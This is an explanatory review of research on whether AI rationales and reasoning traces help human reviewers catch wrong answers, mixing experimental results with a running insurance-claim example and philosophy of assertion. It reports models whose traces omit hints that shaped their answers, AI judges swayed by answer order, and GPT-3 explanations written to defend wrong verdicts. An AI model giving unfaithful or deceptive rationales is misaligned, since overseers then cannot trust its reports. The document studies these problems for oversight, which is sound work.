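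In the other experiment, 153 property experts estimated how much a balcony, the city and the local share of Green voters added to the asking price of German flats. Those who saw the system's explanations changed their estimates by 299 euros on average, compared with 165 euros for those who saw only its predictions. Their final estimates followed the explanation about 50 per cent more closely when it matched their own view of whether a feature raised or lowered the price.

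This asymmetry fits a rational response to a doubtful source as well as it fits confirmation bias. Bauer and colleagues regard it as confirmation bias, arguing that a person following Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it fitted her beliefs. But when a source may be unreliable, Bayes' rule allows her to trust it more for agreeing with her, as the example of the surprising study showed. The asymmetry should then be weaker for beliefs held with less confidence, and the experts showed none for such beliefs. The lay investors' response is harder to defend as rational, since their beliefs about competitive borrowers made them lose money.

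The experts also confused explanations of how the system arrived at its predictions with evidence about flats, and revised their beliefs accordingly. This is reasonable if the system has learned how the market works, but an explanation can be faithful to a system that is wrong about balconies. A rationale's faithfulness therefore doesn't protect a reviewer against accepting its content. Such changes in belief also complicate any study in which the same people repeatedly rate explanations from one system. If the early explanations have shifted their beliefs towards the system's, the later ones may seem more plausible for that reason alone.

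### Seeing what a rationale argues for

Readers do much better when asked only which conclusion a rationale supports. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges, language models that compare two answers to the same request and decide which is better. Developers use their verdicts to rank other models and train new ones. The study compared verdicts and rationales from twelve judges in seven languages with the preferences of human annotators.

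They then gave 390 of the judges' rationales to readers in English, Norwegian and Urdu, with two readers per language. The readers had to say which answer each rationale favoured without seeing the request or either answer. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the readers identified the judge's verdict from 87 per cent of the rationales and the correct verdict from 2 per cent. For most of the rest, they said they couldn't tell. Pairs of readers who saw the same rationales agreed on 92 per cent of them.

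"Wrong" here means the judge disagreed with a human label. One annotator chose each label and another person reviewed it, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible opinions, especially on questions like which answer sounds more natural. This hardly affects the readers' result, because they only had to identify the judge's decision.

The result shows that people can work out which conclusion a text supports without accepting it, and even without knowing what the text is about. But the conditions were unusually easy. The readers had no opinion of the two answers because they had never seen them, and some rationales presumably named the winner outright. An automated check suggests that such statements don't fully explain the result. After the researchers masked explicit statements of preference, a program still found the judge's wrong verdict in 59 per cent of cases and the human label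 in 22.5 per cent.

None of this required the readers to assess quality. "The policy excludes river flooding, and the house stands near a river" is a bad argument for refusing the claim, but a reader can easily tell which decision it is meant to support. A reader who answers "refusal" has understood the argument without yet assessing its quality. Mikhailov and colleagues leave the quality of the judges' reasoning beyond this point to future work.

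Rationales for wrong verdicts may have weaknesses that readers could detect. In an automated comparison, they covered 21 to 23 per cent of what the human annotators had written in support of their own choices, while rationales for correct verdicts covered 36 to 39 per cent. However, the researchers did not check this comparison against human judgment, and even a well-argued rationale for the opposite verdict would leave out some of the annotators' points.

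### Which sentence made the difference?

A model writes its reasoning trace before it answers, and each new sentence can depend on the earlier ones, so the trace seems to offer more than an explanation added afterwards. A reader might hope to follow the process itself, which requires knowing which earlier sentences influenced a later one. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people could identify those influences.

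They defined influence by deletion. Take a question q and a trace with sentences s₁, s₂ and so on. Let M(q, …) be the next sentence that the model writes when it has the question and the sentences so far. Then an earlier sentence s_c influences a target sentence s_t if

M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1}) differs in meaning from M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1} without s_c).

The researchers deleted one sentence, kept the others, and had the model regenerate the target sentence that followed them. They set the model to always give the same output for the same input, so that only the deletion could change the result. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences out of 10. The researchers counted scores of 2 or less as a difference and 8 or more as no difference, and discarded the rest. They could not test the sentence directly before the target, because the model would write that sentence again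 if it were deleted.

The study used 50 questions made from traces by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 school arithmetic problems. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to find the only one of the four that had influenced the target. As a hint, they saw how the target would have begun if the model had not had that sentence.

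The 80 participants, all with university degrees, were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 per cent. A technical education, familiarity with reasoning traces and time spent on a question made no detectable difference to accuracy.

Pooling people's answers helped only a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was correct on ten of the 25, or 40 per cent. The paper's results section gives this figure, but its abstract gives 42 per cent, which is impossible because 42 per cent of 25 is ten and a half. Ten is more than the six or so expected from guessing, but with so few questions the difference could be luck.

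One of the published questions shows what participants were up against. The problem is that James runs three sprints three times a week, 60 metres each, and the model has to find the weekly total, which is 540 metres. The target sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These were the four candidates:

| Candidate | Sentence in the trace |
|---|---|
| A | Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right? |
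| B | A restatement of the problem, ending "each sprint is 60 m" |
| C | Hmm, let me break this down step by step. |
| D | First, let's understand the components here. |

The correct answer is C, "let me break this down step by step". When the researchers deleted it, the model stopped listing the facts and began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". B is the obvious choice because it is the only candidate that mentions 60 metres, but the model still wrote that each sprint was 60 metres after the researchers deleted B.

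### What the deletion test misses

The model didn't need B because the length of a sprint also appears in the question, which was left intact. Removing one sentence at a time can't detect the influence of information that appears twice. For example, the handler's file might contain a surveyor's report and a neighbour's photograph, each of which proves that the river flooded. If only one is removed, the system still refuses the claim because of the other. By this test neither had any influence, though removing both might change the decision.

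Arithmetic problems make this likely, because the question contains every number and the trace keeps repeating them. In another of the test's questions, the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get Charleston's. Participants most often chose the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which is one of the two facts that justify the multiplication. But the trace repeats that fact just before the target, so deleting the chosen sentence changed nothing. The correct answer, "Seattle has 20 sheep", also states a fact that appears elsewhere, so repetition doesn't always hide an influence.

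The test can also count a difference that doesn't matter to the reasoning. In a problem about a dance class, the model originally wrote that 16 divided by 4 is 4. After the deletion, it began to calculate 25 per cent of 16 by multiplying by 0.25, which is another way of doing the same sum. In a problem about discounted glasses, deleting the opening words "Okay, let's see", which have no bearing on the total, led the model to state the total immediately instead of first writing "Wait, is that right?" Most participants had chosen a sentence that calculates the discounted price and so helps make the total correct.

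A reader who follows the justification will often lose marks on this test. The marking is fair, because the instructions asked which sentence's removal would change the model's output, and "Okay, let's see" was the correct answer. It is surprising that such phrases steer these models, and nobody could learn this by reading for sense. But the 29 per cent figure doesn't show that people misunderstand the argument in a trace, or that they can't judge whether its steps support the answer. Levy and colleagues write of a fundamental gap between how people interpret these texts and how models use them. Their evidence supports this for influence from one sentence to the next, but the test did not cover whether people can tell which facts the final answer depended on.

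The two models' results suggest that participants were following something other than influence. They scored 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9 per cent on Qwen-3's, where guessing would have given about 25 per cent. To do worse than guessing, they must have been drawn to particular wrong sentences. Sentences that justify the target without being needed for it would have that effect.

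### Predicting the next case

Counterfactual simulatability, a measure proposed by Yanda Chen and colleagues in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), avoids some of these problems by changing the case instead of the trace. A reader studies a system's answer and its explanation, then predicts how the system would answer related questions. In the paper's example, a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model would also answer "yes" for penguins. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled her about the model, even if she found it convincing about eagles.

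The measure has two parts. Precision is the share of the reader's inferences that turn out to be right:

precision = related questions where the system answers as the reader inferred / related questions where the explanation allows an inference

Generality is how varied those related questions are. It is needed because an explanation that applies to almost nothing can be precise without being informative.

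For the flood claim, the handler might make four predictions from the two sentences about the river.

| Change to the file | Her prediction | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| The water came from a burst pipe | Pay | Pay |
| The policy covers river flooding | Pay | Pay |
| The family claims half as much | Refuse | Refuse |
| The house is in another postcode | Refuse | Pay |

The precision is 3/4. The failure shows that the system refused partly because of where the family lives, which its rationale left out. She could not have discovered this by reading the two sentences.

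Following the justification helps a reader on this test, unlike on the deletion test. If she thinks the answer about James depends on the length of each sprint, she can predict that the total will rise from 540 to 720 metres when the sprints are 80 metres long. The trace repeats the number, but this doesn't affect the test because researchers change the question itself. However, anyone who can multiply could predict 720 without reading the trace, which is the same difficulty that González and colleagues found. To show that the explanation contributed anything, researchers have to include cases where the system makes mistakes, and compare readers who saw the explanation with readers who didn't.

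The score also depends on which changes someone tries. If the handler had never varied the postcode, she would have recorded a precision of 100 per cent. A system could also behave as its rationale implies for some other reason, for instance if it reacted to a surveyor's firm that only handles river floods. High precision is evidence that a rationale is a good guide to what the system will do in cases like those tested, which is often what an overseer needs, but it does not prove that the rationale is faithful.

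Chen and colleagues applied the measure to models including GPT-4 and found that the explanations had low precision and that precision did not correlate with plausibility. If this holds for newer models, how convincing a reviewer finds a rationale does not indicate how well it predicts the system's behavior. This is the empirical counterpart to Jacovi and Goldberg's argument from principle.

### How faithful are reasoning traces?

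Two papers from 2025 that Levy and colleagues cite apply similar reasoning to traces. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint. If it doesn't, a reader would naturally predict that the model would have given the same answer without the hint, which is wrong in these cases.

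James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such a hint 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model not trained in reasoning. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and another group of colleagues used six kinds of hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. R1's two figures differ because the studies used different hints and scoring, so neither should be quoted as a general measure of how faithful its traces are.

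These experiments test a narrow case, in which a model can use a hint about a multiple-choice question in a single step, without writing anything down. The trace may leave out less when a task is so long that the model has to work through it in text, because the model then needs what it writes. Developers have also replaced both models several times since, so the percentages are out of date, though the method may not be.

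If an AI judge prefers an answer because it is more relevant, as its rationale says, it should prefer that answer whether it comes first or second. In a more recent test, Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers and found that the judges kept their verdicts in only 64.8 per cent of comparisons on average, ranging from 31 per cent for the least stable model to 87 per cent for the most stable. On average, the judges chose whichever answer came first both times in 15 per cent of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4 per cent.

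The judges gave no rationales in this part of the study, so it doesn't directly measure how faithful their rationales would be. They might also be more consistent when they have to explain their verdicts. But if the order of the answers still influences them, a rationale that discusses only relevance will omit one of the causes of the verdict, and a reader who sees the answers in only one order can't notice the omission. Swapping the answers and running the judge once more would test for this without requiring an opinion about which answer is better.

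## Does an AI rationale help reviewers catch wrong answers or draw them into agreement?

The claims handler can rarely run the system again with a different postcode. She has to decide whether to accept its recommendation with two sentences of reasons to go on and other claims waiting. A useful rationale would increase her sensitivity, meaning her ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, while a merely persuasive one would only make her readier to say yes. How often people agree with a system doesn't show which effect the rationale had.

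Most experiments on this question ask people whether an AI system's answer is correct, so they measure how people judge the conclusion. Researchers worry about two biases in particular. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to information against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A reviewer who has just read a fluent answer from a system she considers reliable is susceptible to both.

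### Arguments for and against the same answer

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to multiple-choice questions were. They used 100 questions about everyday life, with the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom", the right answer, was that bedrooms are private and quiet, and the argument against it was that many people share one. Five people rated each answer in each condition, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

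The table averages the results for the study's two sets of questions.

| What raters saw with the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by about 0.45 points but lowered the ratings of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect others not to argue for what is obvious, so an argument that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio may make a reader wonder whether it is. Another possible explanation is that the ratings without arguments came from an earlier collection, and the new raters may have avoided the ends of the scale, which would lower high ratings and raise low ones. The change of raters could therefore also partly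 explain why the gap narrows in the last column.

The comparison between the conditions with arguments doesn't have this problem, since those ratings come from the new collection. When raters saw an argument for an answer instead of one against it, they rated right answers 0.88 points higher and wrong answers 0.93 points higher, so the direction of the argument affected both about equally. Nearly everyone is competent to answer these questions, and the arguments contained no new evidence, only circumstances the raters could have thought of themselves.

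In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding an explanation to an AI's verdict changes its effect on people. Their 589 participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. Each headline had one honest explanation and one that defended the wrong verdict.

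Wrong verdicts shifted people's beliefs even without explanations, and adding explanations shifted them further. Explanations for wrong verdicts raised belief in false headlines by an estimated extra 0.32 points and lowered belief in true headlines by an estimated extra 0.72. People also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, which is the finding in the paper's title. This could be true even if deceptive text is no more persuasive, because people may already have been inclined to believe true headlines and doubt false ones, leaving them less to change after an honest explanation.

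The study also provides some evidence on whether readers notice bad logic. The researchers classified a deceptive explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict. Readers' belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation was invalid, which suggests that some readers saw that the reasons didn't establish the verdict. For true headlines, the estimate was −0.31 and not statistically significant. The deceptive explanations of true headlines argued that the headlines were false, so readers who discounted an invalid explanation should have believed the headline more. If the two estimates are comparable, invalid explanations may therefore have lowered belief in headlines in general, for some reason other than readers noticing the bad logic.

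People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were no better protected from deceptive explanations, and believed false headlines slightly more after reading one. However, they rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, which may itself have made them feel knowledgeable.

### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, so that participants couldn't just work out the answers themselves. They recruited high-school graduates, who would recognise the concepts but could seldom solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

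The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups saw the answer with either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation that another model had written to defend the answer, or a two-sided explanation that gave reasons for and against it. The first two columns of figures in the table come from the paper. Sensitivity (d') and response bias (c) are calculated from them using the formulas introduced earlier. A more negative c means that people were more ready to accept answers.

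| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d' | c | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

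False trust is the paper's main measure. It is the share of wrong answers among those that people judged correct:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw only the answer could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who saw the trace did at least as well as those who saw the two-sided explanation, with both groups judging 60.4 per cent of answers correctly. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

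False trust was highest when participants saw the answer alone, although the introduction also states that traces and one-sided explanations increased it above that level. A footnote acknowledges the result and attributes it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. Compared with no explanation, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with both the two-sided explanation and, by smaller margins, the summary of the trace. The paper claims this happened only with the two-sided explanation.

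These figures are also too weak to show that traces work. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points between two groups is about one standard error, the amount by which such differences typically vary by chance. With the two-sided explanation, acceptance of wrong answers fell by about that much, from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent. Even the difference in d' between the trace and the answer alone is only about 1.6 standard errors. These estimates treat every judgment as independent, although each person made eight and everyone saw four of the same problems. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons. At most, the study suggests that every kind of explanation may have helped somewhat, and that one-sided explanations and full traces also made people more lenient.

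Participants' opinions of the explanations were again a poor guide. They said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the trace, but a different model had written the one-sided explanation afterwards from only the problem and the answer. People accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they didn't. Their judgments were more accurate when they didn't find it helpful (67 per cent against 56). A helpful trace may have persuaded them, or they may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

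### How often the system is wrong

Half of the answers in this experiment were deliberately wrong, which made mistakes frequent enough to study. The share of wrong answers also affects which explanation looks best. Suppose an organisation's system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and its reviewers respond to right and wrong answers just as these participants did. Of 1,000 answers, 950 would be right and 50 wrong. The results with the trace and with the two-sided explanation would be as follows.

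| | Full trace | Two-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 27 | 23 |
| Right answers rejected | 238 | 307 |
| False trust | 3.7% | 3.5% |

The two-sided explanation would prevent about four wrong acceptances but cause 69 more needless rejections. That is a good trade if a wrong answer can kill a patient and a rejection only means a second look, but a poor one if each rejection takes an hour of a specialist's time. Real reviewers would probably learn that the system is usually right and become more lenient in both conditions. False trust would then be low almost regardless of the explanation, so it would be a poor measure of how carefully reviewers were reading.

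The same problem affects studies in which people and a model work as a team. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. This suggested that people can catch a model's mistakes by questioning it. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had taken fewer turns on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 against 5.6), and people did best when they hadn't talked to the model at all.

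A simpler strategy, answering when you know and deferring to the model when you don't, would explain this pattern. For example, if a person knows 30 per cent of the answers and the model gets 60 per cent of the rest right, the team scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72 per cent. The team can score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone evaluating a rationale. The strategy stops catching mistakes once the model knows everything its reviewers know. In another test, people answered questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed, and they could not have known the answers beforehand. The researchers found no relation between turns and accuracy on that test.

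### Twenty minutes of research

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave reviewers better conditions than most studies do. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer with reasons from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and estimated again. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final judgment. Half of them also received a list of research questions that the same model had written to help them check its answer.

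The model answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly. Participants finished with 73 per cent right if they had the research questions and 74 per cent if they did not, a difference well within chance. After 20 minutes of work on each question, they were no more accurate than if they had copied the model's answer every time.

On average, participants grew more confident in the model's answers after reading them, and again after their research, even for the 12 questions that the model got wrong. Their confidence rose less on those questions, so they did pick up some signs of error, but the signs were too weak to stop it from rising. Participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

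This reasoning is not foolish in itself. If a careful search would have exposed a mistake, then finding nothing is evidence that there was no mistake. Suppose a reviewer starts out 75 per cent confident, and that her research would expose 40 per cent of wrong answers and would never cast doubt on a right one. When she finds nothing, she should now be more confident:

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.60) ≈ 0.83

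This increase is justified even if the answer is wrong. But her research exposes 40 per cent of wrong answers, and her confidence in those falls to zero. Her average confidence in wrong answers is 0.60 × 0.83 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.50, well below the 75 per cent she started with. In general, research cannot on average make a reviewer more confident in wrong answers if she knows how much it can reveal. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that they overestimated what their research could have revealed, though an unusually misleading set of 12 questions could have the same effect.

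Recchia and colleagues call the result confirmation bias and suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. The handler could make this mistake by looking up the policy, finding that it does exclude river flooding, and feeling surer that the family's claim should fail. She would have confirmed a premise that was never in doubt without learning anything about where the water came from.

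The model's research questions did not steer people towards its mistakes. Experts judged that only 39 per cent of the questions for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson to the truth, and 55 per cent of those the model had marked as high priority. In the first of two waves of participants, the group with these questions did slightly but significantly worse than the group without them. A system that gives no sign of its mistake may also give poor advice on where to look for it.

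### Reasons on both sides

If a rationale for one answer makes people lenient, adding the case against it might make them stricter again. Before the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who each answered four difficult questions with help from an older model, GPT-3.5. All could question the model freely, and half first read an argument for each of the two possible answers. People who read the arguments got 73 per cent right, those who did not got 69 per cent, and the model alone got 75 per cent. The group without the arguments scored significantly below the model, but there was no significant benefit from reading both arguments.

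*Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of the paper, reports that talking to the model multiplied the odds people gave its answer by about five when they didn't read the arguments, but only by about three when they did. People who read both arguments also did better on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

However, the arguments did not detectably widen the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones. This suggests that the arguments mainly made people less willing to follow the model. Since the model was right three times out of four, following it less tends to reduce accuracy. People who read both arguments did slightly worse on a standard measure of how far stated probabilities are from the truth (0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better).

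Palod and colleagues' figures fit this fairly well. People who saw the two-sided explanation were about as ready to accept the answer as when they saw the answer alone, while the one-sided explanation made them more ready to accept it. Sensitivity hardly differed between the two kinds of explanation (0.54 and 0.44). When Palta and colleagues' raters saw both arguments, their ratings fell between those for either argument alone. All three results suggest that a two-sided explanation sways people much less than a one-sided one, but none clearly shows that it helps them tell which side is right.

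A two-sided explanation could help reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones if the case against a right answer were visibly weaker than the case against a wrong one. In one of Palod and colleagues' examples, the system had solved a calculus problem correctly. The "reasons against" listed slips that somebody might make, such as forgetting to halve a quantity, but identified none in the solution. A reader who could follow the steps would see that the objections were empty, but other readers would see two confidently worded paragraphs, one on each side. The people who most need the explanation may therefore benefit least from seeing both sides. When participants said they could not solve a problem, their accuracy was 57 per cent with the two-sided explanation and 59 per cent with the trace.

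These were single, fixed arguments. Recchia and colleagues make no claim about stronger procedures such as debate between AI systems, in which each side can answer the other.

### What the reader can check

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) began by observing 16 people who thought aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. They agreed with its first response in 33 of 34 cases when it was right and in 9 of 13 when it was wrong. Across both parts of the study, people reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and in 7 of these cases they had checked a source. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the board's size wrong, and a participant who had accepted its answer found the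 mistake only when she looked at the sources.

Inconsistencies in a model's answers also helped people catch errors. One participant got two dates from ChatGPT for the launch of Tesla's first car, first 2008 and later 2006. The participant kept questioning it, checked each date separately, and got the right answer. In the preliminary study with GPT-3.5, people answered correctly 72 times when the model had previously got the question wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model gave the right answer this time. In another 40 cases, people noticed contradictions in its answers or worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways.

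Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment in which people saw one fixed response to each of eight questions, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. In one of the explanations, Brazil has about 213 million people and South America about 440 million, so Brazil has less than two-thirds of the total. A reader can check that this conclusion follows from the figures, because two-thirds of 440 million is about 293 million, but she needs a source to check the figures themselves. An inconsistency would help in a different way, by proving that something in the text is false without any outside information.

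People don't necessarily read the sources, though. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues note in *Show me the evidence* (2026) that participants in that experiment clicked on a link only 22 to 28 per cent of the time, so the links may have worked partly by looking respectable. Their own experiment made checking easier by opening the sources in the same window. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict, its percentage certainty, and the two documents it had based the verdict on. Some participants also read an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a control group read neither. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

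Nearly everyone looked at the evidence, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. They used the system's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong. That gives a d' of about 1.0, which was almost the same in all three groups. When people had the documents at hand, explanations made them neither more likely to agree with the system nor better at spotting wrong verdicts. The explanations may have saved some reading, since 83 per cent of the control group opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 per cent of the groups with explanations, who judged just as well.

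The certainty percentage had a larger effect. People used 63 per cent of the high-certainty verdicts and 47 per cent of the low-certainty ones, although the researchers had chosen claims so that half the verdicts at each level were wrong. People may rely on a number they have no way to check, even when they can check a premise. Some participants also took statistics in the documents as a sign of a respectable source, though the researchers had removed all source names.

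Because every participant could open the documents, this experiment can't establish that the documents made the difference. The claims might simply have been easier to judge than exam problems in chemistry. People may also have chosen "do more research" more freely because it is a milder response than calling an answer wrong. But the freelancers could check premises too, with 20 minutes and the whole internet, and this helped them little. They had to find the relevant passage of law or surgery themselves and then understand it, whereas Warren and colleagues' participants had two short, relevant documents one click away. Whether a premise can be checked in principle seems to matter less than whether the reader can check it with the time and knowledge she has.

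### Errors of omission

The experiments so far tested whether people accept an answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to judge the reasoning itself. Each participant saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI system's step-by-step reasoning about it, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers had planted an error in most cases and checked that the rest had none.

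| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | d' |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | |
| A missing premise or step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

These results are fairly good for untrained readers, and they follow the same pattern as the studies of answers. A reader can find a contradiction by reading the text and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but to notice a missing premise, she has to work out what a complete argument would contain. Omissions were also the most common kind of error when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six current models.

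Participants who agreed with a verdict also tended to trust the system (a correlation of 0.82) and were somewhat less likely to report an error (−0.29). Park and colleagues infer that people who agree with an outcome examine the reasoning less. They may be right, but participants answered the question about errors first, so the correlation could also arise because finding an error gave them a good reason to agree less.

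Confident wording affected participants, apparently without their noticing. When the researchers added phrases such as "it is evident that", the odds that a reader reported an error fell by almost 40 per cent compared with neutral wording, while agreement and trust stayed the same. This estimate combines flawed and error-free reasoning, so confident wording may have made readers less inclined to report errors in general rather than worse at finding them.

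Attaching the policy and the surveyor's report to every recommendation would help the handler notice when a rationale cites a river flood that never happened or an exclusion that doesn't exist. It would help much less if the family had bought extra flood cover and the rationale didn't mention it. She could confirm both sentences of the rationale against the documents and still refuse a claim that the insurer has to pay, because neither sentence gives her a reason to look for the extra cover.

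## Do AI systems commit themselves to what they say?

Suppose a junior colleague had told the handler to refuse the claim, having overlooked the family's extra flood cover. When the cover came to light, he would have to show that refusal was still right or withdraw his recommendation, and she could blame him for not checking. Speaker commitment is the responsibility a speaker takes on to defend, retract or answer for what they say. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can take on any of this responsibility. Their dispute concerns the premises and conclusions that a rationale states. It doesn't concern whether the premises support the conclusion, which doesn't depend on who states them, or whether a stated reason influenced the system's answer, since a system could stand by a reason that had no influence.

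Most of the dispute is about assertion, the act of stating that something is true, because a speaker who asserts something commits to it more than a speaker who guesses or supposes it.

### What a speaker takes on

In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili divides the commitment into two parts. Accountability means that if the claim is false, others may criticise the speaker and trust him less. Discursive responsibility means that if someone asks whether the claim is true, the speaker has to give adequate reasons for it or take it back. If the colleague had said "I guess the water came from a river", he could answer "How do you know?" by saying that he didn't know. Because he said "The water came from a river", he can't dismiss the question so easily.

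Having to defend a claim and being open to blame if it is false are separate responsibilities, and a speaker can have either without the other. In one of Marsili's examples, a man suggests at dinner that two absent colleagues are having an affair, though he knows they have other reasons for staying away. He only offered a guess, so he doesn't have to prove it, but people may still blame him when they find out what he knew. Someone who agrees to argue, in the style of Jonathan Swift, that eating children is commendable has to answer challenges, but it would be wrong to blame him for the thesis being false. So a machine that answers every challenge may still not be accountable for what it says.

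The philosopher Robert Brandom developed an influential version of this view in the 1980s and 1990s. He held that a person who asserts something takes on a responsibility to justify it if necessary and permits others to use it as a premise. Marsili notes that Brandom counts only claims incompatible with the assertion as challenges, such as "No, a pipe burst". Marsili also counts questions such as "Is that true?", which chatbots probably face more often.

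Marsili doesn't think commitment is enough for assertion. A person could say "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed" and so accept the responsibilities without quite claiming that Socrates never existed. His definition therefore adds that the speaker must put the claim into words and present it as true.

Another account defines assertion by a rule, much as the rules of chess define its moves. In Timothy Williamson's version, one should assert only what one knows. Other versions replace knowledge with belief, justification or truth. Such a rule governs whether a speaker may make a claim, whereas commitment concerns the speaker's obligations after making it. On this account, a machine can assert something only if it is subject to the rule. Philosophers disagree about whether that requires understanding the rule and deliberately accepting it, or only an implicit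 grasp that shows in behaviour.

Other accounts start from the speaker's mind. Liars assert things they don't believe, so asserting a claim doesn't require believing it. But Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that assertion involves deciding whether to say what one believes, which a machine without beliefs can't do. H. Paul Grice's account of meaning also requires intentions about the hearer. The speaker intends the hearer to believe something, to recognise this intention, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. On this account, a chatbot would need some conception of its reader's mind.

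### Can anyone sanction a chatbot?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, propose two requirements for being able to assert. A system's outputs must have a descriptive function (roughly, they are supposed to be true or informative), and those who deal with the system must be able to sanction it. A language model that has only learned to predict text lacks the descriptive function. Models that developers have trained further to make correct or sourced statements may have it. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that nobody can sanction either kind of model, so neither can assert.

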